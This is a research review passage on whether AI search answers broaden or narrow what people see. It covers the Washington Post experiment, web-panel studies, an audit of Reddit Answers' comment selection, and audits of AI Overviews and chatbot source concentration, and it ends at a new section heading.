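Field data come from people who search for their own reasons, whereas in the experiments on leading questions, researchers chose the topics and participants knew they were being studied. The strongest evidence that AI answers broaden what people see is a randomised test that *The Washington Post* ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before the public launch of its search tool, Ask The Post AI. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers.

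### The Washington Post experiment

The newspaper assigned each reader to one of two groups when they first searched. The control group of 26,639 readers saw an ordinary ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 readers saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that linked to up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

Lee and colleagues used software to sort 370,654 articles into 58 topics, such as housing, opioids and the Catholic Church. Articles can belong to several topics, so if a reader opens an article that is 60% about politics and 40% about economics, that adds 0.6 to the reader's total for politics and 0.4 to the total for economics. An AI answer on the screen also counts as one item, and its topics are averaged from the articles it cites.

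The main measure is the effective number of topics, calculated with the same formula that Wright and colleagues applied to claims. For example, if a reader gives 70% of their attention to one topic and 10% to each of three others, they cover four topics, but the effective number is 2.6.

| Measure | Control group | AI group, answers and articles | AI group, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
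| Share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| Effective number of topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Items on widely shared topics per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by a widely shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

The "widely shared" topics are the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group. When answers counted, consumption of these topics rose by 69% and consumption of the other 44 rose by 95%, so the widely shared topics fell from about 50% of the total to 46%. Readers could consume more of the widely shared topics and still cover a wider range because their total consumption rose.

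Readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often. They went straight from one search to another 22% of the time, compared with 10% in the control group, and opened about 5% more articles overall. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment on Google, by contrast, AI overviews reduced clicks to websites.

A plausible explanation for the extra breadth is that people who choose from a list tend to pick popular topics, whereas the measure counts the topics of every article an answer cites. Readers in the AI group did not ask about less popular topics. The answers also did not cite articles on less popular topics than the ordinary results for the same query, though Lee and colleagues could check this for only a minority of searches.

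### Whether a displayed answer counts as reading

AI answers account for 98% of the increase in consumption of widely shared topics. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the effective number of topics per reader was nearly the same in both groups. Readers in the AI group opened articles on somewhat less popular topics, and slightly fewer of them opened any article on a widely shared topic.

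The result therefore depends on treating an answer on the screen as equal to an opened article. By a rough calculation from the study's word counts, an answer had about 70 words and an article about 1,200. Lee and colleagues also tried counting an answer as half an article, which lowered the gain from 0.97 topics to 0.61. They did not try a weight as low as the difference in length suggests. However, readers in the AI group spent 13 seconds longer on each search, so many of them probably read the answers.

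Averaging the cited articles also makes an answer look broad. An answer that cites five articles on five topics gets an effective number of 5, even if its text draws on only one article. The gain per reader rose from 0.97 to 4.22 when the researchers estimated topics from the text of the answers instead, and fell to 0.32 when they reran the topic software from a different random starting point. The gain was positive every time, but its size is very uncertain.

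The figures per reader include only people who consumed at least two items. Because a displayed answer counts as an item, 61% of the AI group were included but only 30% of the control group. The averages therefore compare somewhat different kinds of reader. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, for example in device and earlier visits, but adjusting for these differences changed the results little.

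The evidence that readers in the AI group had more in common is limited, because most of the measured increase comes from more of them consuming anything at all. Lee and colleagues scored how similar the topics of every two readers in a group were, and the average was 0.026 in the control group and 0.068 in the AI group. A pair scores zero if either reader consumed nothing, which was much rarer in the AI group. Among pairs in which both readers consumed something, the average works out at about 0.070 in the control group and 0.086 in the AI group. This smaller difference reverses if each article counts towards a single topic.

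### Topics and viewpoints

A reader can read about many topics and get only one side of each. The topic of Israel and Palestine reached the most readers in the control group. Two answers about Gaza that cited the same articles would get the same topic score, even if one gave only one side's account and the other gave several. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that summaries may obscure disagreement, and that two readers who saw the same topics may not have seen the same viewpoints.

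The formula for entropy shows how the two kinds of diversity combine for one reader:

D(topics and views) = D(topics) × D(views within topics)

D is the effective number of topics, which is 4.58 in the control group and 5.55 with AI answers. Suppose that a reader in the control group meets two opposing views equally often on every topic. The effective number of combinations of topic and view is then 4.58 × 2, or about 9.2. If AI answers give one side 80% of the space and the other 20%, the effective number of views within each topic falls to 1.65, and the total is 5.55 × 1.65, also about 9.2. The narrower range of views would therefore cancel the whole gain in topics. If each answer gave only one side, the total would fall to 5.55.

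The experiment measured only the first factor. The second could also have risen, because an answer based on five articles may include more sides than the one article a reader would have opened. Nobody has published an analysis of the answers' text that would show whether it did.

The archive also limits the result, because neither group could see a view that the *Post*'s editors had not chosen to publish. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT choose among publishers, so they can also drop a source by passing over its publisher, which the system in this test could not do.

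### Where people go on the web

Browsing panels use software to record the pages volunteers visit across many sites. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used such a panel to study 4,394 people in the United States who began using a chatbot regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. These people visited more different websites per week after they started, and the increase shrank but persisted over the following 12 weeks. In a week with one chatbot visit, they went to about 2.4 more sites than in a week with none.

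Gholami and colleagues call these results descriptive, because people may turn to a chatbot when they have a complicated task that would send them to many sites anyway. The same problem arises in their second dataset, from 308 volunteers, where search sessions with an AI Overview involved 17.2 sites on average, compared with 12.1 without one. Overviews tend to reduce clicks, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Long research sessions give Google more chances to show one. Chatbot users visited about 21 sites in sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, but about 6 in sessions with a chatbot alone.

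Another panel study, *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2026), covered more than a million desktop users in 2022 and 2023. According to a summary in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), people who adopted language models searched less and browsed less, particularly on smaller sites.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their use of ordinary search engines rose for about four weeks, then declined, and after 20 to 30 weeks was about 39% below its earlier level. Gholami and colleagues stopped after 12 weeks, too early to see most of this kind of decline. But Shi and colleagues counted searches, so nobody yet knows whether the wider range of sites also disappears.

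ChatGPT sends few people to other sites. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, and that 74% of the households using ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months. Many of the ChatGPT sessions were probably requests for a draft or a calculation, which need no source, but the gap remained when the researchers compared sessions that took place during similar browsing.

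Visits from ChatGPT were spread over more sites than visits from Google. On a standard index of concentration, traffic from Google scored 3.5 times as high as traffic from ChatGPT. But within a single household, visits from ChatGPT were no more varied than visits from Google, and they were less varied in weeks when the household followed at least five links from each. Different households apparently went to different specialist sites, so a wider spread of traffic across the web is not evidence that any one person sees a wider range of sites.

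ChatGPT also sent a smaller share of its referrals to social media than Google did, by 15.7 percentage points, and a larger share to reference and academic sites. People who follow ChatGPT's links are thus less likely to land on a forum where others describe their own experience.

Zhou and colleagues found that visits to news and media sites from AI platforms were three to eight times more concentrated than visits from ordinary search. The average political slant of the sites was similar on most platforms, but the AI traffic was less spread out across the political spectrum. Between 53% and 66% of it went to sites that a rating service places in the political centre, compared with 31% of search traffic, partly because AI platforms send more people to academic journals and institutions. These figures are commercial traffic estimates, and a site's rating is only a rough guide to the views in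 any one article, but they come closer to measuring viewpoints than a count of topics does.

### What people ask ChatGPT and what they get

Panels usually record which pages people visit, not what they type. *From Searchable to Non-Searchable* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 234,839 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. It classified 79% of users' messages as requests a search engine could not readily answer, such as editing a text or writing fiction. These messages were more varied than the searchable 21%. Yu and colleagues also put the searchable questions to Google, and its top five results were more diverse than ChatGPT's answers (diversity scores of 1.052 and 1.027). On creative topics, however, ChatGPT's answers were more diverse (1.190 against 1.114).

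The researchers calculated these scores by converting each text into an embedding, averaging the embeddings in each group, and measuring the distance from that average to the farthest text. A single unusual text can therefore determine a group's score, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The researchers checked the result for users' messages by replacing the maximum distance with the 95th percentile, but the paper reports the same value, 1.0329, for both groups. Either the difference between the groups disappears on this measure or one of the numbers is a misprint.

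The measure would also miss most disagreement, because a text's embedding depends very little on which side the text takes. Like the *Post* experiment, the study shows how much the subject matter varies.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a loop in which narrow answers lead to narrow questions. Users' messages became less diverse as conversations went on, by 4.6% after 70 turns. But an answer that was one standard deviation more diverse predicted a next message that was only 0.5% more diverse. This link is much weaker than the laboratory results on confirming queries would suggest.

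### What a field experiment on viewpoints would have to record

Most of the tools for a better experiment already exist. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension can change a results page without drawing attention. Among participants whose overviews it removed or left in place, over 95% noticed no change or were unsure. The SearchLog extension (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) captures queries, rankings, AI summaries, clicks and scrolling. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment that combined data on what 9,386 social media users saw and did with repeated surveys of their political attitudes. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) uses entropy to measure the spread of political stances in the news articles users received, as Lee and colleagues did for topics.

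Before anyone searches, researchers running an experiment on viewpoints would need each participant's position and a list of the main viewpoints on each question, drawn from sources outside the system. Without that list, they could not detect a view missing from both the search results and the answer. For each search, they would also need the user's exact words, the queries the system made from them, the documents it retrieved and the full text of the answer. The company that runs the system would have to supply the queries and documents, because a browser extension records only what reaches the screen.

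With these records, researchers could tell whether a view disappeared in retrieval or in synthesis. They would also need to know how long the answer was on the screen, which sources people opened and which views those sources contained. They could survey participants immediately afterwards and again some weeks later, asking what they now believe, whether they can give the reasons for a view they reject, and how common they think each view is. Lee and colleagues suggest isolating the effect of synthesis by keeping the queries and source articles fixed while varying the answer. One group could get an answer that includes the dissenting articles' arguments, and another group an answer that leaves them out.

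The sample would have to be large. In Agarwal and Sen's two main groups, 770 people made 70,132 searches in two weeks, or about 91 each. If one search in a hundred concerned a contested question, each person would contribute about one such search. A study with 10,000 participants would then collect only about 450 of them from people who hold a view shared by 5% of the population.

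## An audit of Reddit Answers

Reddit Answers lists the posts it used for each answer, so outsiders can download the discussions under those posts and check which comments reached the answer. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) did this for 30,000 answers in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*.

Reddit Answers launched in December 2024. It grew from 1 million weekly users in early 2025 to 15 million by the end of that year, according to Data Phoenix's *Reddit suggests it sees AI search as a major growth opportunity*. Çelebi's *Reddit search traffic jumps to 80 million weekly active users* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors in February 2026 that AI search works well for questions without a single answer because it brings together many users' perspectives. Whether Reddit Answers does this depends on whose comments it picks and how it uses them.

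### How the audit worked

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, called subreddits. A member posts a question, other members comment, and readers vote the comments up or down. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Goyal and colleagues chose 20 communities where people ask for advice on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were small, with a median of 210,000. They collected posts from August 2025 to July 2026 and took 500 questions from each community. Reddit Answers refused about 75% of full posts, mostly because of their length, so they used a language model to condense each post into a short question, such as "How long was your longest health anxiety flare-up?"

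They asked the system all 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart. Then they downloaded the whole discussion under every post that the answers listed, a total of 337,690 threads and 14.68 million comments from 8,590 communities. The comments that the system did not use are the most valuable part of this collection, because they make it possible to tell whether the system favors popular comments or whether most comments in those threads happened to be popular.

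The audit treats the listed posts as the retrieved ones, so it cannot distinguish a post that the system found and then discarded from one it never found.

### Which posts the system retrieves

Asking the same question again often returned different posts. The lists of posts were identical in 41.8% of pairs of runs for questions from large communities and 24.6% for questions from small ones. When two lists for a large community differed, their median overlap was 0.26 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of posts in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten posts that share four would score 4/16, or 0.25.

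When repeat runs used the same posts, 89.6% of answers were nearly identical for large communities and 74.8% for small ones. When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs of answers for large communities was nearly identical. Goyal and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation between runs comes from retrieval. This assumes that the system writes every answer afresh, as they report, because a system that sometimes reused a stored answer would produce the same pattern.

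Because of this variation, one user may see a view that the next user misses. If a view appears in 40% of runs, an audit that runs a question once will miss it 60% of the time, and an audit that runs it three times will still miss it 22% of the time. The answers were similar even when their sources changed, with a median embedding similarity of 0.91 across all pairs of runs for large communities. But embeddings barely reflect which side a text takes, so two answers could be that similar even if only one mentioned the dissenters.

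A typical answer drew on posts from about seven communities, and fewer than one post in five came from the community where the question was first asked. For questions from small communities, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones, so the views of large communities could be standing in for those of small ones.

However, a system that ignored size would produce much the same figures, since a small community has mostly larger ones to draw on and a very large community has mostly smaller ones. For questions from large communities, 61.8% of the posts did come from smaller ones. Across the 20 communities, when the questioner's community was ten times as large, the communities used as sources were only 1.6 times as large. The large communities had about 17 times as many subscribers as the small ones, but by that estimate, answers to their questions drew on communities only about 1.8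 times as large.

The way the researchers condensed the posts may also have steered the system away from the small communities. They told the language model to remove nationality unless the question depended on it, and five of the ten small communities serve a single country. A post from a New Zealand finance community became "How long are you fixing your mortgage rate right now?" Nothing in that question indicates New Zealand. A user in Auckland might have named the country, or the system might have used their location.

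Because every question came from a real post, Goyal and colleagues could also check whether the system found that post. It did for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones, so small communities were not at a disadvantage on this test. The system was more likely to find posts with higher scores, and posts that matched their question much better than anything else in the community. The second tendency helps people with an unusual problem, but it would not help surface an unusual opinion on a common problem.

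For 79.3% of a sample of 589 questions, none of the posts the system listed was closer in meaning to the question than the original post. The researchers infer that better matches do not explain why the system goes to other communities. But the questions were condensed versions of the original posts, so those posts were almost bound to match them closely. A post can also match a question perfectly but have no useful replies.

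### Which comments it selects

After finding the threads, the system selects comments from them. Goyal and colleagues compared selected and unselected comments within the same thread, so differences between popular and obscure threads could not distort the result.

The selected comments had a median score percentile of 0.91, so half of them outscored about nine in ten of the comments in their thread. The median for the rest was 0.45. Of the selected comments, 92% replied directly to the post rather than to another comment, compared with 53% of all comments. They also appeared earlier, at a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. Early comments have more time to collect votes, and earlier experiments cited in the paper found that existing votes influence later ones, so the system favors comments that had this advantage.

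Comments with zero or negative scores made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.53% of those selected. Reddit marks comments as controversial when they draw many votes in both directions. These were about one-sixth as common among the selected comments as among the rest.

The researchers measured the effect of each feature as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a comment with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The odds ratio for personal experience is 0.789. If a second comment in the thread is the same length but one standard deviation higher on this measure, its odds are

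0.111 × 0.789 = 0.088

which is a chance of 8.1%. The table applies the same calculation to other features. The last column repeats the comparison among comments that reply directly to the post.

| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | A 10% chance becomes | Odds ratio among direct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score within its thread | 2.88 | 24% | 2.86 |
| Longer | 1.79 | 17% | 1.77 |
| More formal | 1.49 | 14% | 1.33 |
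| More directive ("should", "must") | 1.07 | 11% | 1.06 |
| Warmer towards other people | 0.92 | 9% | 0.87 |
| More positive emotion | 0.80 | 8% | 0.96 |
| More personal experience | 0.79 | 8% | 0.87 |
| Marked as controversial | 0.74 | 8% | 0.58 |

Each row except the last gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. Score has a much larger effect than style, and the penalty for personal experience is modest for any one comment.

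The audit measures "personal experience" by counting certain kinds of words, including "I", other personal pronouns, past-tense verbs and words for feeling and perceiving. "I felt shut out at every family dinner" would score high, while "Deaf children of hearing parents often miss dinner-table talk" would not, even if the same person wrote both from the same memories.

Reddit's voters share some of these preferences, since formal comments tended to get higher scores and personal ones lower scores. Score, position and age account for 37% of the penalty on personal experience. Among comments with the same score, position and age, the odds ratio for personal experience was still 0.860, so the system adds to the voters' bias.

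### What happens to personal accounts

The writing stage changes the comments much more than selection does. Goyal and colleagues compared the language of the selected comments and the answers for 1,000 questions. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments but 0.06% in the answers. Past-tense words fell from 2.7% to 0.9%.

Suppose a commenter writes, "I got my implant at two and nobody taught me to sign, and I regret it." An answer might turn this into "Consider teaching sign language alongside an implant." This keeps the advice but doesn't tell the reader that it comes from someone who lived with the consequences, or that it may rest on one person's account. The researchers call this "evidentiary flattening".

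However, the drop in first-person words overstates how much personal experience is lost. A summary such as "Several adults with implants regret not learning to sign" contains no first-person words but still shows whose experience the claim comes from. Words about feelings were about as common in the answers as in the comments. Reddit Answers also prints short quotations with links to the comments. The 0.06% figure is so low that it probably excludes these quotations, so readers may still see some testimony in them. The fall in past-tense words is better evidence that stories are turning into advice, although present-tense summaries ("users report") would also lower that figure.

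Other AI systems write in much the same impersonal way. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 the same questions and required them to search the web. First-person singular words made up 0.3% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.9% of GPT-5's. These models were not rewriting Reddit comments, and only 18 of their 4,932 citations across all the tests pointed to Reddit. Users of those models who wanted first-hand accounts from Reddit would mostly have had to use Reddit Answers or read the threads themselves.

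An answer can also attribute to a community something that its members never wrote. Goyal and colleagues split some of the answers into 2,000 single claims and had two AI models check each against the quoted comments, the other listed comments and the most similar comments elsewhere in the threads. One model found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and the other found none for 11.0%. Both found no support for the same 8.7%. The true rate is uncertain because the results differ so much, but both models found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

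### Downvotes and minority views

Goyal and colleagues infer that the shortage of downvoted and controversial comments makes minority or contrarian positions less visible before the system starts writing. The figures on scores are solid, but the inference about viewpoints is weaker because the audit did not record what position any comment took.

People downvote for many reasons. *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021) notes that Reddit's etiquette discourages downvoting an acceptable post merely out of dislike, but that only some users follow this. Newcomers who break a rule they did not know about also collect downvotes, as do the targets of "brigades", groups from a hostile community who vote together. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) therefore treats a downvote as one community's judgement. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*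 (2024), a study of gun discussions, notes that downvotes let members respond to offensive material but can also keep differing opinions out.

Many of the audit's questions, such as what the D: drive on a computer is, have no opposing camps. A downvoted reply to that question is probably wrong, so a system should skip it. In a medical community, a downvoted comment may be dangerous.

Even where low scores reflect disagreement, few comments score low enough to be affected by the tenfold shortage. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a set of threads express a minority view, and that a fifth of those have zero or negative scores, about four times the overall rate. If the system picks comments with such scores a tenth as often as others and otherwise chooses at random, the minority's share falls only from 10% to 8.6%. The general preference for high scores could do more harm. Half of the selected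 comments came from roughly the top tenth of their thread, and comments expressing a view that most readers dislike may seldom rank that high, even when their scores are positive.

A marginalised viewpoint can also be popular in the communities where its holders gather. A system that prefers high scores might select a comment in favour of sign language first from a community of Deaf adults but pass over the same comment in a community of hearing parents. For such groups, which communities the system draws from could matter more than which comments it selects within them. The audit cannot test this, because its small communities are places like a British jobs forum and a marriage forum, and it did not record who the commenters were.

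Some views never reach a thread. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) surveyed 58 members of political communities on Reddit, who gave 439 responses about whether they would post a particular opinion. When they thought that most members agreed with them, 52.8% of responses indicated a middling likelihood of posting or lower. When they did not think so, 72.1% of responses did. They were also less willing to upvote other people's comments expressing opinions they took to be in the minority, which would push such comments down. The survey asked about imagined situations, and people may be more open in communities that give advice. If the pattern holds there too, an audit that compares selected comments with unselected ones will underestimate the loss of minority views, because unposted views are missing from both.

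The audit also compares the answers with everything in the thread, including comments that hardly anyone reads. Reddit normally shows highly rated comments first, so a person who opened a thread and read the top three would also see mostly popular opinions. An answer that draws on seven communities might include more positions than that person would see. To measure this, an audit would have to compare the answers with what people read.

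### Relevance as an alternative explanation

A comment that answers the question directly is likely to get upvotes, to reply to the post itself, and to be fairly long and formal. The system may be selecting direct answers, and its tendency to select high-scoring and formal comments could be a side effect. Goyal and colleagues did not measure how well each comment answered the question, but they ran two checks on this explanation.

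First, they repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post, which removed most of the side conversations. The effect of score hardly changed, while the effects of formality and personal experience shrank but remained (last column of the table). Positive emotion lost most of its effect. The small effects of hedging and certainty disappeared, and the researchers draw no conclusions from them. This check is useful, but direct replies also differ in how well they answer the question.

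The second check used Oster's delta, which estimates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to a feature, relative to the measured factors, to reduce the feature's effect to zero. Researchers usually treat a value above 1 as reassuring. Delta was 6.0 for personal experience and 2.7 for formality.

These delta values depend on how much of the selection unmeasured factors could explain. The measured factors explained 13.0% of the variation in which comments the system selected. Following a common convention, Goyal and colleagues multiplied this by 1.3, which assumes that relevance and all other unmeasured factors would raise the total only to 16.9%. That limit is low for a system meant to find relevant comments. If relevance raised the total to 26%, delta would fall, by a rough calculation, to about 1.8 for personal experience and 0.8 for formality.

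A more serious problem is that the statistic can overstate how robust an effect's sign is. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, prove that an unmeasured factor can reverse an effect at a delta of 1 or less, even when reducing it to exactly zero would take a much larger value. In one study they re-examined, reducing the effect to zero took a delta with an absolute value of 32, but the effect could change sign at 0.586. The result can be more robust if researchers have grounds to rule out very large biases. The method also assumes that the unmeasured factor is unrelated to the measured ones. That may not hold here, because the measured factors include a comment's score, and people presumably upvote comments that answer the question.

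The audit clearly shows that Reddit Answers tends to select high-scoring comments, but it can't establish why. A retriever that looked only for relevance might select many of the same comments. To test whether score matters apart from relevance, researchers could have people rate how well each comment answers the question, without seeing its score, and then compare equally relevant comments. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations, and note that a causal test would require changing a comment's style or visibility while holding everything else fixed, which outsiders cannot do on a live site.

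The cause of an omission matters less to readers than the omission itself. A personal story dropped for not answering the question directly is still missing. But the cause affects the remedy, since reducing the weight of votes would do little if the system were not using them.

### What the researchers recommend

Goyal and colleagues consider retrieval the most promising part to improve, since a better writing model cannot summarise comments it never receives. They suggest that Reddit train its own retriever and reward it for covering substantively different perspectives, representing several communities and including informative comments that few people have seen. This goes further than O-RAG and WARP, which aim to match the mix of opinions in a corpus. The retriever would need a way to tell when two comments express different views, which the audit lacks. In medical or legal communities,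 it would also need a check on quality, or it could promote bad advice along with overlooked experiences.

They recommend that answers keep first-person accounts attributed to the people who wrote them and separate one person's experience from a pattern across many comments. For instance, an answer could state that one adult regrets never learning to sign, and that most of the parents in the listed threads were glad they chose early surgery. This would take some space, but it addresses the audit's clearest finding and does not require the system to judge which views are marginalised.

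The system could make disagreement visible by deliberately retrieving minority perspectives, placing contrasting comments side by side and letting users choose whether answers draw on one community or many. The researchers also want answers to show whether a recommendation has broad support or comes from a few commenters. This helps readers weigh the advice, but in the experiment by Govers and colleagues, showing percentages of agreement pushed readers towards the majority view. A label such as "most commenters agree" might do the same.

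The researchers also suggest that the system could run a search several times and warn users when the sources keep changing. Users might take this warning to mean that people disagree, or that the answer is wrong, when it means only that another search would have found other posts. The researchers have not tested any of these designs on users, but they propose an experiment in which people make the same decision after reading the original threads, a Reddit answer or a reply from a general chatbot.

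The audit may soon be harder to repeat. Reddit offers no research access to its AI answers, so Goyal and colleagues collected them through the public website. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit will begin testing a login requirement in the last quarter of 2026. If Reddit adopts it, outside researchers might need accounts. Reddit has also planned to use AI to personalise the site for every visitor, according to Data Phoenix. If that extends to answers, different accounts could get different answers to the same question, and researchers would have to test many accounts to separate this effect from random variation.

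## Audits of chatbots and AI summaries that search the web

Reddit Answers draws on one public site, so outsiders can read the comments it left out. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT search the open web, and neither Google nor OpenAI publishes a list of the pages its system rejected, so auditors have to work from what users see. They count the sites an answer cites, check its claims against those sites, and record its tone or the parties it mentions, but only some of these measurements can reveal a missing view.

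### The sites that answers cite

Many first-hand accounts appear only on forums and social media, which search-enabled GPT models hardly cite. In the 11,000-question audit by Huang and colleagues, social platforms made up 0.1% of the citations in GPT-4o-mini's answers, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary Google results. At about three citations per answer, 0.1% is roughly 30 links in the whole audit. GPT-4o-mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites, against about 10% for both Google systems.

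GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the questions came from a set of Google searches collected around 2018. Most ask for facts, such as the date of the first mobile phone call, for which an encyclopedia is a sensible source. But Kirsten and colleagues also found almost no social media among the sources of two GPT-4o systems, except on questions about products, where the share was 5% to 7%. The GPT-5 answers that Goyal and colleagues collected for comparison with Reddit Answers rarely cited Reddit either. ChatGPT itself may behave differently from the developer versions that Huang, Kirsten and their colleagues tested. For example, it cited Reddit more often than those versions did, until its Reddit citations fell suddenly in August 2026, as Klonick and DiResta describe.

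AI Overviews cite more of this material, but still less than the results page below them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* covers 7,583 overviews, collected by sending Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Sites where users post their own content, including YouTube, supplied 14.2% of the overviews' citations and 49.9% of the other links on the same pages. The 49.9% is far above the 13.4% in the audit by Huang and colleagues, partly because it includes every link on the first page, about 32 on average, rather than the usual ten. In both audits, roughly one overview in 14 cited Reddit.

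AI Overviews also draw on different pages from ordinary search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, ordinary search results and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries in December 2025. The overlap between overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18 on the Jaccard index, which is equivalent to two lists of nine pages sharing about three. Ordinary search put one of the web's thousand most popular sites first for 52.7% of queries, AI Overviews for 40.0% and Gemini for 32.6%.

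Grossman and colleagues conclude that AI search favours more niche sites. For overviews, this is mainly true of the first source, and the gap shrinks to 1.3 percentage points when all sources are counted. A niche site also does not necessarily carry a minority view. On cochlear implants, it could be the page of a small Deaf association or the blog of a clinic that sells the operation.

Sources can also be missing because their publishers block AI systems from using them. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although Google Search and AI Overviews both did. All of them block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that keeps a site's content out of Gemini. This probably explains why IPPR found no BBC content in Gemini's answers but plenty in AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues don't know why sites that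 block Google-Extended also appeared less often in AI Overviews, which the setting is not supposed to affect.

### How concentrated the sources are

If a few outlets supply most of the citations, those outlets' choices decide much of what readers see. Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market:

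HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each outlet's percentage share. Ten outlets with 10% each give an index of 1,000. In IPPR's research, the leading news brand had an average share of 34%. If one outlet has that share and nine others split the rest equally, the index is 34² + 9 × 7.33², or about 1,640.

Nielsen applied the index to the ten news brands that each of IPPR's four AI tools cited most. All four were far more concentrated than any route to online news that Nielsen and Richard Fletcher had measured in Britain in 2017, including search, social media and direct visits to news sites. The comparison is rough, as Nielsen acknowledges, because the 2017 data mostly track what people read over time, whereas the AI figures come from 100 test queries.

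Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, also found that chatbots drew on fewer news outlets than Google News. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three chatbots for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs, and ran the same topics through Google News. Over the week, Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini also gave outlets that have partnerships with OpenAI higher positions and more space than the other systems did.

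*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by contrast, found that citations in AI answers were less concentrated than links on ordinary results pages. The ten most cited sites received 29.7% of the overviews' citations, while the ten most frequent sites on the ordinary pages had 54.5% of the links. The two findings are compatible because an answer system can spread its citations over thousands of websites and still rely on a handful of outlets for news. Half of the queries in this study were about sport, the researchers counted sites of every kind, and YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms filled much of the ordinary page.

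Different systems also rely on different small sets of sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five leading models the same question about each of the 35 US Senate races daily for the 18 days before the November 2026 midterms, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common. GPT's most used news source was AP, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS and Grok's was the *New York Times*. Voters as a whole therefore drew on a wider range of outlets than any voter who used only one chatbot.

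Minici and colleagues treat each outlet as a distinct editorial perspective, so they take fewer outlets to mean fewer viewpoints. This assumption is more plausible for partisan media than for other outlets. Several local papers may print the same agency report, and a broadcaster may interview a surgeon, a hearing parent and a Deaf teacher in one programme. A concentrated list of sources makes narrow answers more likely, but auditors still have to read the answers to check whether they are narrow.

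### From the cited page to the finished text

Huang and colleagues checked how much each cited page contributed to an answer. For 1,100 questions per system, they split the answers into single statements and the cited pages into blocks of about 100 words. A language model estimated how likely each block was to support each statement. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same answer.

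The size of that gap is uncertain. Pages of under 200 words scored 17.7 points below average, and pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below. Forum posts are often short and often complaints, and the researchers examined each feature separately, so the figures don't show which one matters. Scraping problems are another possible cause. Social platforms often block automated visitors, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* left these sites out of its claim check for that reason. If a scraper saves a login notice instead of a discussion, the discussion will seem unused even if the overview drew on it. If the gap is real, a short, unhappy forum post by an adult who grew up without sign language would be at a disadvantage because of its length, tone and source.

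*Measuring Google AI Overviews* also includes the largest check of whether the cited pages support what an overview states. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each with the full text of the cited pages, and found no adequate support for 11.0% of them. The largest group of these, 7.0% of all claims, is labelled "omitted", meaning that no cited page mentions the claim. The check does not count viewpoints that the cited pages contain but the overview leaves out. For example, if an overview on implants summarised three hospital pages perfectly but left out a fourth page by Deaf adults, none of its claims would be marked as unsupported.

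For 1.4% of claims, the cited pages contradicted each other and the overview presented one version as fact. Some of these may be real disputes where the overview gave only one side, though the published example is the release year of a film. For the remaining 2.7%, a cited page directly contradicted the overview.

The 11.0% is probably too high as an error rate. Weather forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages, and some claims may have come from the social media pages they did not check. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

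### Hedging, verdicts and praise

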